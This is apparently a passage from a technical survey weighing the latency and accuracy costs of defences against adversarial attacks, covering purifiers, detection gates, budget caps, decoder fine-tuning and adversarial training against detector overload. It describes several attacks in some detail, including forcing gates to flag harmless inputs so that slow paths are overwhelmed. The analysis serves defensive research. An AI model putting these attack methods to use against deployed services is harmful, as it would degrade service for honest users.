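Purification can also remove phantom objects. In tests cited by Gu and colleagues, a purifier called PDM-Pure brought the number of detected objects back to the normal four or five under four different attacks. The tests did not measure time, so they don't show whether the purifier saved more time than it used. In another study, on attacks that push work from a device to the cloud, attackers who knew the defence defeated all twelve input-cleaning methods tested.

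Limiting the amount of work often adds less overhead than either defence. One method in the survey caps the number of objects that reach the tracking software. It added about one millisecond per frame and cut the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%, though the attack had not been adapted to it. The cap does not correct wrong outputs, so it cannot replace a defence against adversarial examples designed to cause errors.

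### Measurements in deployed systems

Nobody appears to have published measurements of a diffusion purifier's delay, throughput or missed deadlines in a service with real users. Gu and colleagues looked for whole-system tests of defences against availability attacks, running from the attacked input to an outcome such as a missed deadline or a collision, and found none.

The closest example for purification comes from a test vehicle. In *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) protect a network that labels each point in a laser scan as road, car, person and so on. Their purifier alternates five times between pulling the scan back towards the measured one and cleaning it with a small network, without using diffusion. They ran it on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, using data from a 20-minute drive through a city.

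The paper describes the system as real-time but gives neither milliseconds nor frames per second. Its evidence is that the purifier has only 50,000 parameters, compared with four million in the network it protects. Size is a poor guide to speed, because this kind of network applies the same parameters at every point of the scan. One of the paper's benchmark tests uses scans of 65,536 points, so 50,000 parameters could mean more than three billion multiplications per scan. A modern processor may well do that in time, but the system would have to be timed to confirm it.

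The accuracy results from the vehicle may also overstate the purifier's advantage over adversarial retraining. The score measures how well two labellings overlap, with 1 for a perfect match. Under a medium-strength attack it was 0.361 without a defence, 0.437 with the purifier and 0.384 with retraining. Gkillas and colleagues attribute the weak result for retraining to the unfamiliar roads. But they had no true labels for the drive, so they compared each result with the original network's output on clean scans. The retrained network therefore lost points wherever it disagreed with the original, even if it was right. On a benchmark with true labels the gap was smaller, at 0.460 for the purifier and 0.431 for retraining. The attacks in both tests appear to have targeted the labelling network without taking the purifier into account.

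Google and OpenAI have both released adversarially trained assistants, but their reports don't include response times from before and after the training. The clearest timing from a production system is for the keyed scrambling in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues measured well under a millisecond per file, even with three rounds of scrambling instead of Gmail's one. Extra rounds lowered Magika's accuracy long before they caused a noticeable delay.

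## Purifying only some inputs and moving the cost offline

In most services few inputs are attacks, so purifying every input is mostly wasted work. An operator can put a detector, or gate, in front of the purifier and clean only the inputs that the detector flags. This sharply cuts the average delay but shortens the slowest requests much less. Alternatively, developers can do the heavy computation before launch, as in adversarial training.

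### The average and the tail

Suppose a service takes 20 milliseconds per request, including the gate, and a purifier takes another 100, about as long as the one-step purifiers. If the gate flags 2% of requests, 98% take 20 milliseconds and 2% take 120. The mean is

20 + 0.02 × 100 = 22 ms

The p99 is 120 milliseconds, the same as if the service purified every request, because the slowest 1% of requests all come from the flagged 2%. With a 50-millisecond deadline, the service answers 98% of requests on time, which meets a 95% target but not a 99% one. To keep the p99 at 20 milliseconds, the gate has to flag fewer than 1% of requests. To meet a 99.9% on-time target, it has to flag fewer than one in 1,000.

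When attacks are rare, nearly all flagged requests are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate largely decides whether a gated service meets its target.

### False alarms and slow detectors

*Robust and Efficient Adversarial Defense in SNNs via Image Purification* (2024) reports false-alarm rates for a gate in front of spiking neural networks, which are classifiers that pass signals as pulses. The gate flagged between 93% and 100% of attacked pictures, depending on the attack and dataset, but it also flagged 2% of clean house-number photographs, 5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 24% of clean Tiny-ImageNet pictures. In the example above, these false-alarm rates would give mean latencies of 22, 25 and 44 milliseconds, with a p99 of 120 milliseconds in all three cases.

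That gate purifies every picture before measuring how much the picture changed, so it would not save time. If the change is small, the classifier gets the original, which protects accuracy on clean inputs. An early gate in *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) had the same benefit.

False alarms can be far more common in service than in testing. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a low-compute signal for detecting attacks on deepfake detectors, which is how much the detector's output changes when the picture is slightly blurred. The probability that a random attacked picture gives a stronger signal than a random harmless one was 0.997 when the harmless pictures were clean fakes. It was 0.530, barely better than chance, when they were real pictures saved as ordinary JPEG files. A gate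 built on this signal would either flag a large share of ordinary uploads or miss most attacks.

Some detectors take longer to run than the purification they are meant to avoid. *Ptolemy* (2020) proposes hardware support for a detector that traces which parts of a network an input activates. Without that hardware, detection added 50.7 times the normal inference time on ResNet-50. For a model that takes 5 milliseconds, that would add about a quarter of a second to every request.

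Others need several inputs at once. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, compare a batch of pictures with known clean ones, send batches that look clean straight to the classifier and denoise the rest. A live service would have to wait for a batch to fill, and one attacked picture among many clean ones might go unnoticed. Their theoretical argument for the gate is more interesting:

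error on attacked inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + d

where d measures how much the attacked inputs differ from clean ones as a group. An attacker who makes d small to get past the gate also limits the damage the attack can do. However, the theorem uses a measure of difference that is hard to estimate, so the gate uses another, and a small value on the second does not guarantee a small value on the first.

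The most complete recent test of a gated diffusion purifier is in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*. The defence, DGAP, protects classifiers that recognise faked voices:

1. Purify the recording lightly and run the classifier on both versions.
2. Subtract the second score from the first to get the gap d.
3. If d is greater than μ + γσ, purify the original recording strongly and classify the result. Otherwise, keep the original.

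μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on harmless recordings, and γ sets how cautious the gate is. An attack is fragile, so light purification shifts the score of an attacked recording much more than that of a harmless one. The gate flagged over 90% of attacked recordings.

The gate also improved accuracy, because DGAP can purify flagged recordings more strongly than would be safe for all of them. With a classifier called AASIST, the sum of the error rates on clean and attacked recordings was 12.56% when every recording got the same purification and 5.61% with the gate. Under an attack that accounted for the gate, the sum was 25.00%, worse than the 20.00% achieved by rounding the sound values. That attack used BPDA, the crude gradient approximation that overstated DiffPure's robustness, so an attack with a better approximation could raise the error rates further.

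DGAP's γ was chosen for accuracy, but it also affects delay. If the gaps on harmless recordings follow a normal distribution, γ = 0.5 flags 31% of those recordings, and keeping the share below 1% requires γ to be at least 2.33. Even then the gate is slow, because every recording goes through the light purification, which takes six to nine seconds.

### Tripping the gate on purpose

An attacker can slow the service down by making the gate flag harmless requests, without having to fool the protected model. Suppose the service in the example receives 100 requests a second and has one processor for purification, which can clean ten inputs a second. The gate normally sends it two a second, so it is busy 20% of the time. Eight more flagged requests a second would keep it busy all the time but would raise total traffic by only 8%.

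*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attack on a different gated system. A small model on a local device classifies each picture and passes it to a larger model in the cloud when the probabilities of its two most likely labels are too close. Normally it passes on 46.3% of pictures. The attack raised this to 99.9% with changes of up to 8/255, and changes of up to only 0.5/255 had about the same effect. Random noise needed 16/255 to reach 90.9%.

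Attackers who knew less also did well. One who saw only whether each picture went to the cloud reached 88.5% with at most 31 queries per picture. An attacker could learn this from response times, since the local model takes 1.3 milliseconds and the cloud model takes 27.4. A single perturbation, prepared in advance and added to every picture, reached 78.75%.

An attacker may not need to alter a picture to trigger purification. If the gate flags 2% of ordinary pictures, someone who tries them one by one will find a flagged one after 50 attempts on average. The added delay shows which pictures were flagged, and unless the gate is random, the same picture will trigger it every time.

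The damage to other users depends on how busy the slow path already is. Gu and colleagues simulated a queue using times measured on an Nvidia A100. At 50 requests a second, the cloud model was busy 63% of the time without an attack. When attackers sent half of those 50 requests, it was busy all the time, and p99 latency for honest users' cloud requests rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. At 30 requests a second, the same attack raised p99 latency by only 60%.

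A gated purifier could be more exposed than this system. The attack could multiply the cloud model's work per request by at most 2.17, because almost half of ordinary requests already went to that model. If a gate normally flags 2% of requests, an attacker can multiply the purifier's work per request by 50. The rarer the slow path is in normal use, the more spare capacity an operator needs to withstand such an attack.

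Twelve simple methods of cleaning inputs before they reach the gate failed against informed attackers in these tests, and they also lowered the local model's confidence on ordinary pictures. The strongest of them increased the share of ordinary pictures sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 percentage points.

### Limiting the slow path

An operator can limit how much work reaches the slow path instead of trying to recognise attacks. Gu and colleagues call their version bounded escalation. Each user gets a small quota of cloud requests. The system reserves half the places in the queue for logged-in users and serves them first. An optional cap limits the combined requests of all anonymous users. When the system turns a request away, the user gets the local model's answer.

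The test was a flood in which 25 attackers posed as 250 users, so that each fake user stayed within its budget. The p99 figures cover only honest users' requests that reached the cloud.

| Policy | p99, logged-in users | p99, all honest users | Honest anonymous cloud requests turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Budget per user only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
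| Priority for logged-in users only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded escalation with overall cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

In their latency survey, Gu and colleagues use two different baselines to summarise the cap's effect. They measure the fall in p99 latency against the unlimited system, but the rise in rejections against bounded escalation without the cap. With either baseline, the cap restores speed by rejecting half of the honest anonymous requests.

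In a shorter set of simulations, roughly doubling the rate allowed by the cap cut rejections to 3.07% but raised p99 latency to 1,549 milliseconds. Logged-in users had a p99 of about 70 to 76 milliseconds with either cap, so requiring a login protects honest users better than tuning the cap. A cap without budgets or priority did almost as well for honest users as a whole, with a p99 of 94 milliseconds, but it rejected 51.9% of anonymous requests.

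The survey argues for caps because an attacker can look for inputs that a detector misclassifies, whereas a cap doesn't classify inputs. However, a cap also limits honest users whose requests exceed it.

The overall cap lowers the cloud system's accuracy for honest users only modestly, from 89.7% to 85.5% by the team's estimate, because the local answer is usually right. A gated purifier has no similarly harmless fallback, because skipping purification lets through the inputs that the gate flags as most dangerous. One option is to send the overflow to an adversarially trained copy of the model, which is less accurate on clean inputs but offers some protection and adds no purification delay.

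### Building the protection in before launch

If developers can build the protection into the model, they avoid the gate's problems because no request takes a slow path. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different purpose, to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which competitors train a copy of an image generator on pictures collected from the service. The service adds faint perturbations to its pictures so that a model trained on them produces poor images.

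Earlier tools compute a separate perturbation for each picture. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, Wang and colleagues measured the following added cost for pictures 1,024 pixels wide:

| Method | Optimisation steps per picture | Added time | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (single gradient step) | 1 | 4.53 s | 33 GB |
| PhotoGuard | 200 | 119 s | 34 GB |
| Glaze | 200 | 120 s | 34 GB |
| RAPID | 0 | 0 s | 0 GB |

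A service that makes a million pictures a day would need about 52 such processors for the single-step method and about 1,400 for Glaze.

RAPID instead fine-tunes the generator's decoder, the network that turns the compressed picture into the final one. The decoder has to run anyway, so every picture comes out already perturbed.

RAPID has less freedom than a tool that finds the best perturbation for each picture, because one set of decoder parameters has to work for every picture without visibly spoiling any. When Wang and colleagues trained the decoder with the goals used by earlier tools, the protection was weak. Some of those goals depend on an outside target picture and others on random noise, and the shared decoder could not meet them consistently. RAPID's training goal uses neither, and instead pushes the compressed representation of each protected picture away from that of the original.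 An additional colour term steers training towards changes that disrupt the copy.

Like adversarial training, and unlike purification, RAPID replaces work on each request with training done once, and its developers have to choose the protection before they know what competitors will do. Competitors who collect the pictures have no deadline and can purify them first. At its reported speed, UDAP, a purifier by Zheng and colleagues for photos used to customise Stable Diffusion, would take about three and a half days to process 100,000 pictures. It was built for perturbations of this general kind, though not for RAPID's.

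Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic uses a gate against distillation. When a detector flags a request to Claude Fable 5 as a distillation attempt, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A false alarm gives the user a worse answer rather than a late one, so the gate avoids the p99 latency problem. The gate can still miss attackers who spread their requests over many accounts.

### Defences that protect speed itself

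Adversarial training can also protect a model's speed. An object detector proposes many boxes that may contain objects, then removes duplicates by comparing the boxes in pairs, a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). Attacks that add phantom objects slow this step because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes.

The adversarial training in *Can't Slow me Down*, which Wang and colleagues used to bring an attacked detector back up to 43 frames a second, takes account of the hardware. The detector meets its deadline if

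αC²/S + βC/B < T − T_b

where C is the number of candidate boxes, S the speed at which the processor compares them, B the memory bandwidth between the graphics processor and the main processor, T the time allowed per frame, T_b the time the detection network needs, and α and β measured constants. Developers can solve this for the largest C that a device can handle. (The solution printed in the paper has a sign reversed, so the limit would shrink as the available time grew.)

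During training, developers leave an area around each real object free of perturbations. A larger area preserves more accuracy on clean pictures but lets more phantom boxes through, so developers set its size according to how many phantom boxes the device can handle. A faster device can handle more, so it should lose less accuracy.

The loss varies greatly between datasets. The scores below measure how well the detector YOLOv5s finds and labels objects, with 100 as the maximum. Overload is one of the attacks that add phantom objects.

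| Pictures | Clean: ordinary / adversarial training | Under Overload: ordinary / adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (PASCAL-VOC) | 73.3 / 68.9 | 4.5 / 53.3 |
| Driving scenes (BDD) | 50.7 / 34.6 | 4.7 / 26.5 |

On driving scenes, the detector's clean score fell by almost a third. On these scores alone, the training would help overall only if attackers altered more than about 40% of frames. Whether to use it in a car therefore depends on how much harm late frames do.

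*Latency NMS Attacks* reports the tests in which the purifier PDM-Pure removed phantom objects. On one detector, the four attacks had raised the number of boxes left after NMS to between 152 and 300, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues. Ordinary JPEG compression did nearly as well as PDM-Pure against three of the four. But the software counts these boxes after the slow step and never keeps more than 300, so the count doesn't show how much work that step involved. None of the attacks was designed to withstand the purifier.

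A purifier also adds its own delay. On the board where adversarial training restored 43 frames a second, the attack had added about 54 milliseconds per frame, so a purifier that takes longer than that would slow the detector more than the attack does. To keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second, the purifier would have to finish in about 10 milliseconds, a tenth of the time one-step purifiers take on much larger processors. Resizing attacked pictures may be more practical. In another test in the survey, it cut NMS time by 90% on a larger detector.

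*Latency NMS Attacks* also questions whether these attacks matter in practice. Across several kinds of hardware and model formats, the attacks did not cause the delays their inventors had claimed, and later stages could tolerate the delays they did cause. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacked detectors fell below 30 frames a second even on an A100. The survey points to differences in configuration, such as limits on how many boxes enter NMS. An operator should therefore measure the slowdown on its own system before giving up accuracy to prevent it.

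*TrackFlood* (2026) attacks detectors that work without NMS and finds that the overload moves to the tracker, the program that follows objects from frame to frame. In crowded scenes, the tracker took up to 2.2 times as long. The survey reports that the whole system slowed by only 8% to 17% under one version of the attack, and that capping the number of detections passed to the tracker reduced the slowdown to between 1% and 3%. On one detector, though, the cap let through only 42% of the detections in unattacked scenes, which is a large loss for preventing such a small delay.
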